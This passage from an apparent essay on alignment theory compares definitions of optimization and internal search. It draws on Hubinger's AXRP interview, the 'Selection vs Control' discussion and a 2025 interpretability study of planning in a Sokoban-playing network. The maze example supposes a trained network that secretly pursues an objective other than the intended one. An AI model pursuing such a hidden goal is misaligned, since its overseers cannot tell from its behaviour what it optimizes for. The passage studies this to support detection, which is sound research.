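Looking at what the settling part controls seems more promising. When the ball is 5 cm from the middle of its bowl, nothing else depends on its position. The oscillators can pass through a bad seating plan without any guest having to sit next to an enemy. If a robot waits for the oscillators to settle and then seats the guests, the whole system has gone through several options before carrying one out. A tester can check the physical connection between the oscillators and the robot.

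By this standard the bowl isn't an optimizer, and the oscillators are part of one only when something acts on their result. The drawback is that Flint's program doesn't count as an optimizer if nothing uses its answer. Someone who already accepts the bowl as an optimizing system can avoid asking which algorithm a physical system implements, but Hubinger and colleagues can't, because their definition depends on it.

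### What behaviour leaves open in a trained network

In an interview on AXRP, Filan's podcast, Hubinger explained that the mechanism inside a trained network matters because the network's behaviour during training can't show whether it searches for ways to achieve an objective or gets the same results with a collection of rules of thumb.

It also leaves open what a searching network is searching for. In Hubinger's example, a programmer trains a network on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then gives it larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. If the network can still find its way around, it may head for the exit or for the arrow, and its training record doesn't show which. Moving the arrow shows which, as warming the outdoor sensor did for the thermostat. But a network that heads for the arrow might still be following rules of thumb rather than searching.

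Filan suggested that a behavioural definition might be easier to work with, since training mostly selects for behaviour and people couldn't say much about what happens inside networks. Hubinger agreed with both observations but answered that when several networks would behave identically in training, their behaviour can't explain why training produces one rather than another. The explanation has to come from the kinds of internal structure that training favours, such as simple ones. Researchers can't ask how simple a search is without knowing what a search looks like inside.

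*Optimisation*, a post, makes a similar contrast between selection and prediction outside computing. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic through selection alone, while a hacker breaks into a secure system by predicting what will work. (The post uses "selection" for the process that shaped a system, whereas Demski's term also covers a search inside one.) According to the post, something guided by predictions will keep achieving its goal in new situations, at least as far as its model of the world is right, while the products of selection often generalize poorly. The post also warns that people may underestimate how much optimization has gone into something with little visible computation, such as a thermostat that contains only the number 0.9.

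One of the researchers behind the internal-search definition gave a similar reason for focusing on search in a comment on *Selection vs Control*. Given a very different input, a system that searches will still pick an output that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. The researcher had fairly low confidence in this argument. They added that a purely behavioural distinction would be useful, since behaviour ultimately causes the damage, but they and their co-authors hadn't been able to find one.

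The alternative is to look for the mechanism, as *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The network, DRC, is "model-free", meaning its designers did not give it a model of the game to plan with.

The researchers first looked for concepts useful in planning, using probes, which are simple programs designed to read a particular concept from a network's internal values. They then studied how plans form in those values. Finally, they altered the values and confirmed that the plans influence what the network does. This last step was needed because the probes could have detected only a by-product of decisions that the network makes in some other way, just as a wall thermometer can show the temperature without affecting the heating.

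They concluded that the network plans, and that its method strongly resembles a parallel bidirectional search, which works forward from the current position and backward from the goal at the same time. The network began to form plans at the same point in training as it became able to benefit from extra computing time. A tester could check for that ability without looking inside the network, but the ability alone would be weaker evidence, because Flint's program also gets closer to its answer with more steps, and it is doubtful that the program searches.

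The internal-search definition requires this kind of evidence, though finding a plan is not quite the same as finding a stored objective. A network could learn to build plans that put boxes on squares without representing that objective anywhere apart from the planning procedure. A negative result would be less informative than this positive one, because probes detect only the concepts researchers think to look for. Filan's programmer could still learn something from such a study that they couldn't learn from puzzle scores, but would have to repeat the work for each new controller.

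Testing for internal search requires the fourth level of access, because the tester must know what procedure the system carries out. The cap, the bowl and the original thermostat fail, while a thermostat that compares two predictions passes. But the bowl would pass if rolling downhill counted as a search and the bowl's shape counted as a stored objective.
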